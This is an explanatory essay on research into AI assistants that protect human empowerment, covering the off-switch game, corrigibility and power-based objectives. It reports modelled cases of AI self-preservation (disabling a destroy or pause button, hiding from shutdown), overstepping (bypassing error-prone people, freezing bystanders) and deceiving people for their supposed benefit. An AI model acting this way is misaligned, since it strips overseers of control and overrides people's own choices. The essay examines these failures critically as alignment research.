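Researchers call the usual form of the guessing approach an assistance game. The person and the assistant work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the assistant has to infer it from the person's actions. Suppose someone in a corridor could be heading for the kitchen or the garden, and the assistant starts with a probability of 50% for each. The person turns left. If people heading for the kitchen turn left 90% of the time and people heading for the garden turn left 10% of the time, the probability that this person is heading for the kitchen rises to 90%, and the assistant goes to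 open the kitchen door.

This method can now handle tasks with more than 10^400 possible goals (a 1 followed by 400 zeros). *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that uses it to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. When a person starts a roof, the assistant infers its shape and finishes it while they build another part of the house. In a study with human players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to complete a building.

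An assistant that guesses what a person wants can still be wrong, because the person may want something the designers never listed, make mistakes that the assistant treats as intentional, or change their mind halfway through.

### Measuring control in bits

An assistant that doesn't guess a person's goals needs something else to aim for. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, had already proposed a measure of control that doesn't involve goals. They were looking for a general motive that could guide an animal or a robot, not an assistant. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use a corkscrew as an example in their introduction to the subject. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it adds to what they could do.

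Empowerment in this sense is the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens later. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the person's action and S is the state of the world that follows. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about that state before learning the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Four equally likely states amount to two coin tosses, or 2 bits. Suppose a person picks one of four actions with equal probability:

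| Result of the four actions | Uncertainty before learning the action | Uncertainty after | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leads to a different state | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Two lead to one state, two to another | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| All lead to the same state | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Each leads to any of four states at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

In the last row many things can happen, but nothing the person does affects which, so they have no control.

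Klyubin and his co-authors defined empowerment as the highest value of I(A; S) over all the ways the person could choose among their actions. Salge and colleagues show that if every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who always takes the first of four actions with different results still has 2 bits of empowerment, because they could have taken the others. Sen's concept of capability also includes options that people leave unused. The person must also be able to tell the results apart. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv describe empowerment as the options "available and visible" to an organism.

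### Tests against goal inference

Du and colleagues compared an assistant that increases a person's empowerment with one that guesses the person's goal. On a small grid, a simulated person tried to walk straight to a goal, but heavy blocks hemmed them in. The assistant could see the person and move the blocks, but it could not see the goal. They tested each assistant 100 times from each starting position.

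| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% (4.4 steps) | 100% (2.6 steps) |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92% (4.5 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 90% (4.4 steps) | 50% (2.3 steps) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.2 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |

Percentages are the share of trials in which the person reached the goal, and steps are averages over those successful trials.

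The assistant that guessed the person's goal failed when it put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so nothing changed until time ran out. An assistant that increases empowerment would have moved the block, since that gives the person one more square to step into.

A better goal-guesser might have treated the waiting as a clue, and results from the Minecraft assistant suggest that a long list of goals is less of an obstacle than it was in 2020. The table therefore probably exaggerates how often guessing fails today, but it still illustrates the drawback of each design. Guessing got the person out of the centre in about half the steps when the list of goals was short and correct, but when the list was wrong, the person often never reached the goal.

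Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A computer copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the flags. Two versions of the copilot learned from successful landings, and one of them also received a small bonus for increasing the player's control. Exact empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so at each moment the researchers simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the final positions spread.

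Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. The copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the lander, which left the player free to steer it to the flags. The copilot without the bonus sometimes swung the lander away from where the player was heading. Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of survey questions. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that the bonus improved players' performance than that it made them feel more in control.

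The shortcut measures spread, which is not the same as control. In the last row of the table of bits, outcomes are widely spread and the person affects none of them. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, found a closer estimate. They train a neural network to make two predictions of the future, one that takes account of what the person has just done and one that doesn't. The assistant earns a reward to the extent that knowing the person's action improves the prediction:

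reward = log P(future | situation, person's action) − log P(future | situation)

The average of this quantity is the mutual information. If the person's action doesn't affect the future, the two predictions are equal and the assistant gets no reward.

Myers and colleagues tried the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Their assistant produced the highest team score in all three kitchens they tested. In the most cramped one, the team scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant moved at random, 39 when it tried to infer the person's goals and 5 when it used the 2020 shortcut. The alternatives were weak, since two of them did worse than moving at random. The assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate human players, so the result does not show that the assistant would help real people.

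### When more control is the wrong aim

The control bonus in Lunar Lander had to be small. When Du and colleagues made it too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing ends the player's control, so a copilot rewarded mainly for that control can earn more by staying in the air.

Many things people want reduce their options in the same way. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a new child has far fewer holidays to choose from, yet nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. Some of the Ethiopians who asked for grain instead of cash because cash is easy to misuse were also deliberately giving up an option. An assistant trained only to increase a person's control would treat all these decisions as losses.

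An assistant trained to increase a person's control could also increase the wrong kind. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four possible goals, seven switches and three moves. If the assistant blocks every goal but frees the switches, the person can flip one switch or none at each move, which makes eight choices per move and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. If the assistant freezes the switches and opens the way to the goals, the person can reach any one goal at any of the three moves or reach none, which makes 13 possible sequences, or about 3.7 bits.

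An assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the switches, even though they serve none of the person's goals. This is the problem of the tenth brand of washing powder, and it gets worse as the world gets more detailed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies.

Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough period, the assistant's empowerment score sets a minimum for how well the person achieves their goals on average. But the proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over every possible state of the world, so that a person is as likely to want a particular arrangement of dust as a clean room. Without that assumption, an assistant needs information about what people in general care about, even if it never estimates what this person wants today.

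Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore favour measures that estimate how likely a person would be to achieve each goal on a list of goals they might have. This removes the useless switches from the calculation, but somebody has to write the list, and it can leave out what the person wants most, as the ballot in an Indonesian village can.

Myers and colleagues use a version of empowerment that can also fail to distinguish someone who chooses not to use their options from someone who has none. They calculate this "effective empowerment" from how the person actually behaves, which is easier than considering every way the person could behave. Someone who always takes the first of four actions has 2 bits of empowerment on the original definition and none on this one, because an observer who already knows the habit learns nothing from seeing the action. A contented person with fixed habits would therefore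 count as powerless.

### Finishing predictable code

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding assistants that suggest the next lines as a programmer types. They wanted to fix a common annoyance. The assistant suggests a large block of code, the programmer accepts it, and then the programmer has to find and repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. It works as follows:

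1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point. The assistant sees only the text before the cut.
2. Use a language model that has not seen the programming problem to estimate how likely the actual next fragment was, then the one after that, and so on. Multiply these probabilities together as you go.
3. Keep the longest stretch of text whose combined probability stays above a chosen threshold.
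4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the next four fragments had probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 30%. The combined probability falls from 99% to 94%, then 85%, then 25%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write three fragments and leave the fourth to the programmer, because the program could continue in several ways at that point.

This procedure never calculates empowerment directly. It relies on the fact that an action cannot carry more information about the future than there was uncertainty about the action itself:

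I(next fragment; finished program) ≤ H(next fragment)

When the next piece of code is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over how the program turns out, so they lose little by letting the assistant write it.

How predictable a line of code is does not determine how much it matters. A variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. A predictable line can matter a great deal, for instance if most programmers make the same careless choice about how to store passwords. An assistant that always fills in the usual choice works like an employer that automatically enrols its staff in a pension. Programmers can easily change the line, but many will leave it as it is.

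Finding decisions by looking for what a model cannot predict has a deeper problem. A better model can predict more of what a programmer will write, so at the same threshold it will leave the programmer fewer decisions. A model that predicted a programmer perfectly would write the whole program, since Empower has no rule reserving any decision for them.

### What 18 programmers preferred

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 18 people. Each person worked on one of two short Python problems, first for up to 25 minutes without help and then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens (fragments of text) per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

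| | Empower | Same model without training |
|---|---|---|
| People who would most enjoy using it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

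Seventy-eight percent of participants preferred Empower, but with so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 94%. The differences in acceptance and deletion probably were not due to chance, but the difference in relevance easily could be.

People probably liked Empower in large part because it interrupted them less. Based on the averages in the table, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and about 21 from the other assistant, but ignored or rejected about 190 of Empower's and about 310 of the other assistant's. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether people solved the problems faster or more often, so the study is a better measure of how pleasant the help was than of how useful it was.

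The assistant in this study was also less cautious than the description of the method suggests. After a pilot, Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of about 6% because people tended to prefer it. At that setting, the assistant in the earlier example would also have written the fourth fragment. People seem to have wanted an assistant that makes some of the open choices for them, as long as it doesn't go on too long.

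In a larger test, one language model played the programmer and another assisted it on 554 competition problems, this time with a threshold of about 80%. The simulated programmer solved 17.6% of the problems on the first attempt when assisted by an Empower-trained version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model. With the best other version of that assistant in the published table, it solved 7.0%. These figures don't include a programmer working alone, so part of the gain may come from Empower hindering the programmer less.

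All of this work used competition-style problems, which have clear instructions and automatic tests. Ordinary software projects often start from vaguer instructions, and some of the most important decisions are about what to build. A language model wrote the "human" programs in the training data, so the assistant learned what was predictable in a model's code. The assistants had only 8 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading systems have. They also completed text for someone who was typing, rather than answering questions in a chat or writing an entire program unsupervised. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to agents that act on a person's behalf, but have not tested this.

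### The cost to bystanders

An assistant can increase one person's control by reducing someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to organise their own work. Like the assistant that holds viewing slots at ten flats, it doesn't intend to harm the team.

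Yang and colleagues built a test called Disempower-Grid, a set of computer-generated five-by-five grid worlds. In each, a user and a bystander walk to their own goals, score a point on arrival and get a new goal elsewhere. Boxes block them both, and the assistant can move the boxes. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to get the user to the goal. They call the second method "goal inference", but according to an appendix, those assistants received the user's goal, so wrong guesses cannot explain what they did to bystanders.

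To find out whether the bystander had lost control, Yang and colleagues compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random:

bystander's loss = bystander's empowerment with a random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

A layout counts as disempowering if the loss is above zero. Each row of the table gives the share of 100 layouts that were disempowering.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to reach the user's goal |
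|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three turns | 27% | 96% |

The bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant. The two kinds of training differ by no more than chance would explain in the first two rows but by much more in the last two, so the choice of objective mattered most when the assistant was powerful.

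Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the gap between 27% and 96%. A bystander wandering into the user's path makes it harder to predict whether the user will reach the goal, and freezing the bystander removes that problem. The empowerment assistant gains little by doing this, because the researchers already assumed that the bystander moves at random when they calculated the user's control.

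If that is right, the bystander was safer because of how the researchers did the calculation. Neither kind of training taught the assistant to protect the bystander. A designer who replaced the random bystander with an accurate prediction of where the bystander would go might accidentally remove the protection.

In individual games, the bystander lost control in other ways. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. When a bystander began the game trapped in a corner, the assistant learned to leave them there, since the user never needed to go to that corner. The assistant stood on the bystander's goal under empowerment training but not under goal-directed training, so training it to increase the user's control was not always gentler on the bystander.

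The percentages count any loss to the bystander, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect could still leave the bystander slightly worse off than the random assistant does in about half of the layouts. Rates near 50% are therefore weak evidence of harm, while 96% is strong evidence. The comparison in the last row may also make the trained assistants look less harmful than they are, because a random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so.

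These worlds are tiny, and the user and bystander follow fixed rules, so they never learn to avoid the assistant or complain about it. The worlds are also crowded. A five-by-five grid full of boxes is more like the remote Philippine villages where cash raised food prices than the Kenyan villages where neighbours gained from it. Disempower-Grid is good evidence that an assistant can harm bystanders without being told to, but it doesn't show how often this will happen in an office or on a street.

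### Giving the bystander a share

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used another 110 layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before they could score. An assistant that aimed to increase only the user's empowerment took control away from the bystander in 106 of these layouts (96%). The low rate of 27% in the earlier test therefore depended on the setting as well as the training.

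Including the bystander's empowerment raised the bystander's control in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders also scored more points, but users scored significantly fewer, so the assistant became worse at what its user wanted it to do. A company that sells assistants to users has little commercial reason to accept that loss unless its rivals have to accept it too.

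The researchers gave the two people equal weight, but they acknowledge that there is no agreed way to choose the weights. A user who pays for an assistant can reasonably expect it to favour them when both people want the last free meeting room. Freezing a stranger to save the user a few steps is much harder to justify. Adding the two people's scores weighs one person's gain against the other's loss in both cases, whereas a rule against directly interfering with people would forbid the freezing but still let the assistant compete for the room.

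Adding up scores also becomes harder with more people, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) addresses that problem with a measure of power that covers many people at once and allows for their mistakes.

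## Commands, shutdown and risk in an AI that protects human power

An assistant that increases people's control over the world should also leave them in control of the assistant. Their most important option for safety is switching it off. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to remove that option because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

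### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot would not disable its off switch. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

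| What the robot does | Average value to the person |
|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits for a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting is best because the person stops the plan exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, even if it rates the good one as almost certain.

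People make mistakes, though. If the person wrongly stops a good plan or wrongly allows a bad one with probability e, waiting is worth

6 × (1 − e) − 8 × e = 6 − 14e

This reaches zero when e is 6/14, or about 43%. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better by switching itself off, which is at least a safe failure.

A confident robot fails more dangerously. If the plan is good with probability 0.95, acting alone is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. The robot will now bypass anyone who errs more than about 9.5% of the time. (A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake, which favours waiting on the decisions that matter most.)

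Sometimes the robot should act without deferring to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly defines good shutdown behaviour relative to the circumstances. But someone has to decide which people, like the toddler, should not be able to switch the robot off, and in this model the robot decides. The Tanzanian official who said that the state had to act as a father was reasoning about adults in much the same way.

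Designers cannot solve this by making the robot extremely uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, because it can't identify which plans are worth proposing. The loss grows faster when the robot has more plans to choose from.

The result also holds only if asking loses fewer points than the 6 it gains in the example. The robot must already be trying to serve the person, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem. The person's decision must also be the robot's only source of information about what they want. Otherwise, it might disable the switch, find out what they want some other way, and then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that nobody has settled whether real training makes AI systems easier to correct or leads them to guard their goals. Paul Christiano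 argues that an AI that mostly accepts correction will tend to become more correctable. Joe Carlsmith has examined whether training produces systems that guard their goals and left the question open.

### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

Even a person who reasons perfectly may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has found some code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

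| Value of running the code | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should say yes only on the new version, and the average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst old code can do is fail harmlessly. An assistant that cares only about the person's interests will therefore sometimes act without permission.

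The assistant could do better by telling the person which kind of code it has found. The person would then run the code only when it matched, for an average of 2, and could safely make every decision. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can pass on everything it knows, it can always leave the decision to the person.

Letting an assistant share part of what it knows doesn't reliably make it defer to a person more often. Garber and colleagues found cases in which the best assistant deferred less often when it could communicate only a little, or when the person was better informed. So a designer can't assume that adding a short explanation to each request for approval will make the assistant ask more often.

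### Penalties for closing off options

The off-switch game protects only one option, switching the robot off. Other researchers have tried to make a robot preserve options more generally, because correcting its goal after it has started work is of little use if it has already broken the equipment needed for the new goal.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their method attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the robot its task and a set of side goals, which it does not pursue but must stay able to achieve:

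adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (total change in ability to achieve the side goals ÷ total ability if the robot does nothing)

The number λ sets how cautious the robot is. Suppose the robot would score 10 on its ability to achieve each of three side goals if it did nothing. A shortcut earns a task reward of 1 but breaks a vase, which cuts one of those scores to 4. With λ at 0.67, losing 6 of the 30 points brings a penalty of 0.67 × 6/30, or about 0.13, so the shortcut is worth 0.87. A detour that earns 0.9 and breaks nothing is better.

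The side goals don't have to involve vases. Turner and colleagues generated them at random in tests on small grids, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once, so a few random goals can substitute for the one the designer forgot.

The method also penalises gains in ability, which can discourage a robot from avoiding shutdown. A robot about to be shut down could hide in the factory, and hiding would leave it far more able to achieve its side goals than being off. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) presents a related method that measures which states of the world remain within reach. Turner and colleagues describe that method as counting only losses, so it would not penalise the robot for hiding.

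Even with the stricter rule, the simplest version of attainable utility preservation failed the off-switch test. It compared acting with not acting over a single step, and disabling the switch made little difference in that time. A version that looks several steps ahead compares a robot that is still running with one that is off, so the penalty for disabling the switch becomes substantial. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses the problem more directly by combining a penalty of this kind with an explicit definition of a working off switch.

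Too much caution also causes problems. With λ above 1, the robot never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and made every side goal unreachable. The Lunar Lander copilot had the same fault and hovered when it should have landed.

These penalties protect the robot's abilities rather than the person's, which is a more basic limitation. A robot that locks its owner out of the kitchen may still be able to go in itself. The penalties also give the robot no reason to help anyone beyond its assigned task.

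### A formula for human power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to measure people's options directly. Their AI doesn't estimate what anyone actually wants. It starts with a list of goals each person might have and a model of how people behave when they pursue each one. It then calculates:

1. **Attainment:** the chance C that the person would achieve each goal, allowing for their mistakes and other people's behaviour, with a deduction for delay.
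2. **Individual power:** log₂ of the sum of C² over all the goals.
3. **Combined power:** −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξ × individual power) over all the people, where ξ sets how strongly the formula favours those with the least power.
4. **Long-term power:** a similar total over future moments and uncertain outcomes.

The AI favours actions that raise humans' long-term power, but it does not always take the highest-scoring one, because its measure of power will almost certainly miss some kinds.

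Squaring the chances gives more weight to reliable results. Someone who can choose between two certain results gets a sum of 1² + 1² = 2, which is 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, gets a sum of 4 × (½)² = 1, which is no power.

As an example of the third step, suppose ξ is 1, Ana can reliably achieve any of four goals, and Ben can reliably achieve either of two. Ana has 2 bits of power and Ben has 1. Their combined power is −log₂(1/4 + 1/2), or about 0.42 bits. The AI has enough resources to double the options of one of them.

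| Choice | Ana's goals | Ben's goals | Combined power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 2 | 0.42 bits |
| Double Ana's | 8 | 2 | 0.68 bits |
| Double Ben's | 4 | 4 | 1.00 bit |

Either choice adds exactly one bit to one person's power, so an assistant that added up people's scores, like the one in Disempower-Grid, would have no reason to prefer one. This formula, however, favours Ben. Even giving Ana a million goals would leave the total just below 1 bit. When ξ is 3 and seven other people have 1 bit each, nothing the AI could give them would make up for taking away one person's last choice.

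The formula still depends on the list of goals. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham consider avoiding the list by treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but that brings back the problem of counting arrangements of dust.

### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Because the formula allows for mistakes, it can favour a shorter list of options. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one.

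| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 0.7 bits |
| 9 | 56% | 1.5 bits |
| 20 | 34% | 1.2 bits |
| 100 | 9% | −0.2 bits |

Nine options is the best length. An AI that maximised the mutual information between actions and results would keep adding options, because that measure doesn't account for people's mistakes.

But at the recommended length, the person picks the wrong option 44% of the time. In this model, anyone good at choosing gets a menu so long that they choose correctly only a little more than half the time. The formula treats each extra option as a separate goal that would otherwise be out of reach. This fits health insurance poorly, because a ninth plan may be nearly the same as the eighth, and someone who needs cover would be better off with fewer plans and fewer mistakes.

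The AI also asks for confirmation. Suppose the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%. If the AI obeys the first order, the person's chance of getting what they want, after the deduction for delay, is about 89%. If it waits for a second, matching order and starts again when the two differ, the figure is 96.4%. Requiring a third order lowers it to 95.8%, because the extra delay and extra chances for error outweigh the benefit of catching more mistakes, so two orders are best. The AI eventually obeys because the person could achieve nothing through an AI that never carried out their orders.

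A third result is that the AI, if it can bind itself in advance, will commit to responding to people in predictable ways, for example by labelling its buttons accurately. People can plan better when they know what a button does. Heitzig and Potham (2025) present an earlier version of the theory in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, where the AI assumes that people expect the worst action it has not ruled out. They don't claim that this assumption is realistic, but it gives the AI a reason to rule out bad actions.

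These features are attractive in an assistant, and they all come from one objective, without a separate rule for each. They show why any measure of people's options should account for bounded rationality. But the same objective also produces behaviour that few people would want.

### Pausing, destroying and deceiving

Heitzig and Potham modelled an AI that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Under most assumptions, it leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. A pause only interrupts the AI's help to the person, but destroying the AI would end that help permanently, and this loss outweighs the value of having the option to destroy it.

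The AI may also disable its pause button. In one calculation, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one in eleven steps. A more useful AI has more reason to resist being paused, which is a safety problem because people would most need a working pause button on the systems they depend on most.

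The off-switch game helps explain what has gone wrong. In that game, the robot learns from a press of the switch that its plan was bad. Heitzig and Potham's AI learns nothing from a press, because it forms no beliefs about what people want and, in this model, assumes that they press each button with a fixed probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that a robot has no positive reason to wait for a person's decision if it treats that decision as a random event, like lightning.

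Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume there is a small risk that it will break down or start working against people, to keep people from becoming too dependent on it. This assumption might also give the AI a reason to keep the destroy button, but they haven't shown that it would.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to deceive people in some situations. For example, two neighbours might each be willing to help repair a well only if they believe the other will. An AI could falsely tell each of them that the other has agreed. Both would then turn up and repair the well, which would leave them able to do more than before. Heitzig and Potham propose penalising the AI when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own, but they say it is unclear whether such deception is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power. This view is too generous, because the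 AI has made the neighbours' decision for them by controlling what they know, even if they gain a working well.

Another risk is that the AI gains power faster than people do. It might do research to help them and share everything it finds, yet be the only one able to understand some of the results.

The results on menus, confirmations, commitments and buttons are mathematical propositions about toy models with one person and a few possible actions, and some rely on approximations. The predictions about deception and growing AI power are conjectures without formal analysis. None of these predictions comes from observing an AI, so the reassuring ones need as much caution as the troubling ones. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for flaws in the whole approach. They warn, for example, that a system might learn a convenient but false picture of the world in which people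 already have plenty of power.

### Is empowerment almost enough?

In a 2022 essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that a very capable AI would not need a detailed model of human values to be safe, because it could empower people instead. He reasons that more knowledge, money, health and influence usually make it easier for people to get whatever they want in the long run. The argument is strongest for someone who cares about the distant future as much as the present, since their best first step is nearly always to become more able to act.

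But an AI that aimed only to increase people's power would resist choices that use some of it up, as the hovering copilot did. A commenter on the essay gave the examples of a tourist who takes a submarine trip and a protester who asks to be tied to a tree. Others objected that the AI would want people to save money and never spend it, or would try to make them care only about power. Cannell accepts part of this criticism, which is why the title includes "almost". He suggests that the AI should learn people's short-term wishes separately and use empowerment only for the long term. He also argues that a copilot with limited fuel, planning for a longer mission, would land the spacecraft because crashing would end all its pilot's options.

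Critics also pointed to fences on stairs, limits on dangerous drugs and covered electrical sockets. Each removes an option, but most people are glad to have them. Cannell replied that death, injury and addiction remove far more options than a fence does. A child may not understand what the fence is for, so the AI should rely on its own knowledge of the world rather than the child's.

This is a good answer for children, but for adults it returns much of the choice to the helper. An AI that counts the options people will have over a lifetime has a reason to stop them from climbing mountains or riding motorcycles, even if they understand the danger and think it worthwhile. That is strong paternalism in Dworkin's sense, because it overrules their ends. *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* raises the similar case of someone who wants to withdraw from society and live in the mountains.

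A simple version of this has already happened in simulation. Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to keep its leader's choices open. When it planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the leader from entering a narrow tunnel, even though there was a large reward at the far end. When it planned further ahead, it got out of the way. Planning further ahead solved the problem because the tunnel led to something that gave the leader more choice. It would not help someone whose risky choice leaves them with fewer options.

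The sharpest disagreement is about people who want to die. Cannell expects an AI that protects human power to prevent suicide, and thinks this would be right because most suicidal people would choose to end their suffering and live if they could. A commenter replied that several countries allow assisted dying and that it is sometimes the moral choice.

Another commenter imagined an AI forcing someone to sit in front of a box that scrambles their every movement and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. This person has enormous control by the mutual-information measure. Heitzig and Potham's formula avoids this problem because someone who can't predict what the box will do can't use it to achieve any particular goal. The formula improves on the measure Cannell starts from, but it doesn't settle whether people may choose to have less power.

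Cannell says that corrigibility is useful only if an AI starts with the wrong objective, so an AI that correctly empowers people would not need it. But people disagree about the mountaineer and about assisted dying, and a working off switch matters most when they think the AI has judged such a case wrongly. The off-switch game also supports keeping the switch, because a robot that is certain of its objective has the least reason to defer to someone who might be mistaken.

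### Means to harm other people

One critic of Cannell's proposal said it would be terrible if an AI taught people a simple way to build a nuclear weapon in a garage. This knowledge would give each of them a new option but put everyone else's options at risk. A cash transfer can also pay for a weapon, but an AI could give millions of people at once skills that money alone cannot easily buy.

Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to weigh the power a user would gain against the power that victims might lose. Because the formula protects those with the least power, they think the AI would be especially reluctant to hand over the means to harm others. They offer no calculation, but the formula allows a rough one.

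Suppose a user and a neighbour can each reliably achieve 1,024 goals. A tool would double the number the user can achieve, but the user might use it to reduce the neighbour's to one. If ξ is 1 and the AI considers only a single future moment, it would provide the tool if the chance of harm were below about 1 in 2,000. If it gave the tool to a million users in this position, each with a 1 in 2,500 chance of harming a neighbour, about 400 people would lose nearly all their options.

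With ξ at 2, the acceptable risk falls to about 1 in 1.4 million. The designer's choice of ξ therefore greatly affects how much danger to the neighbours the AI will accept, though the neighbours have no say in that choice.

An AI that ignores people's actual goals also gives up some of the best evidence of misuse. A chemistry student and a poisoner may ask for the same instructions but intend to use them differently. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI starts ignorant of people's goals and gradually learns which are likely. That could help it recognise the poisoner, but it would sometimes mistake the student for a poisoner.

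## What people hand over to chat assistants and what developers' rules say

The AI that Heitzig and Potham describe exists only in equations, but hundreds of millions of people already use chat assistants, so researchers can study what people hand over to them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

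### Beliefs, values and actions

Researchers who measure empowerment in bits look at how much a person can affect what happens next. Sharma and colleagues use the word differently. On their definition, a prisoner with few options can be empowered by understanding their position and acting on their own values, while a millionaire can be disempowered by deception. The researchers call someone "situationally disempowered" in so far as:

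1. the person believes things that are false;
2. the person's judgments about what matters are not really their own;
3. the person acts against their own values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might press them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife, which distorts a value judgment. Or the person might know what they think, ask the assistant to write their public comment to save time, and send one that misstates their view.

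By this definition, handing something over is not in itself a loss. Patients defer to doctors, and someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS device can still get where they want to go.

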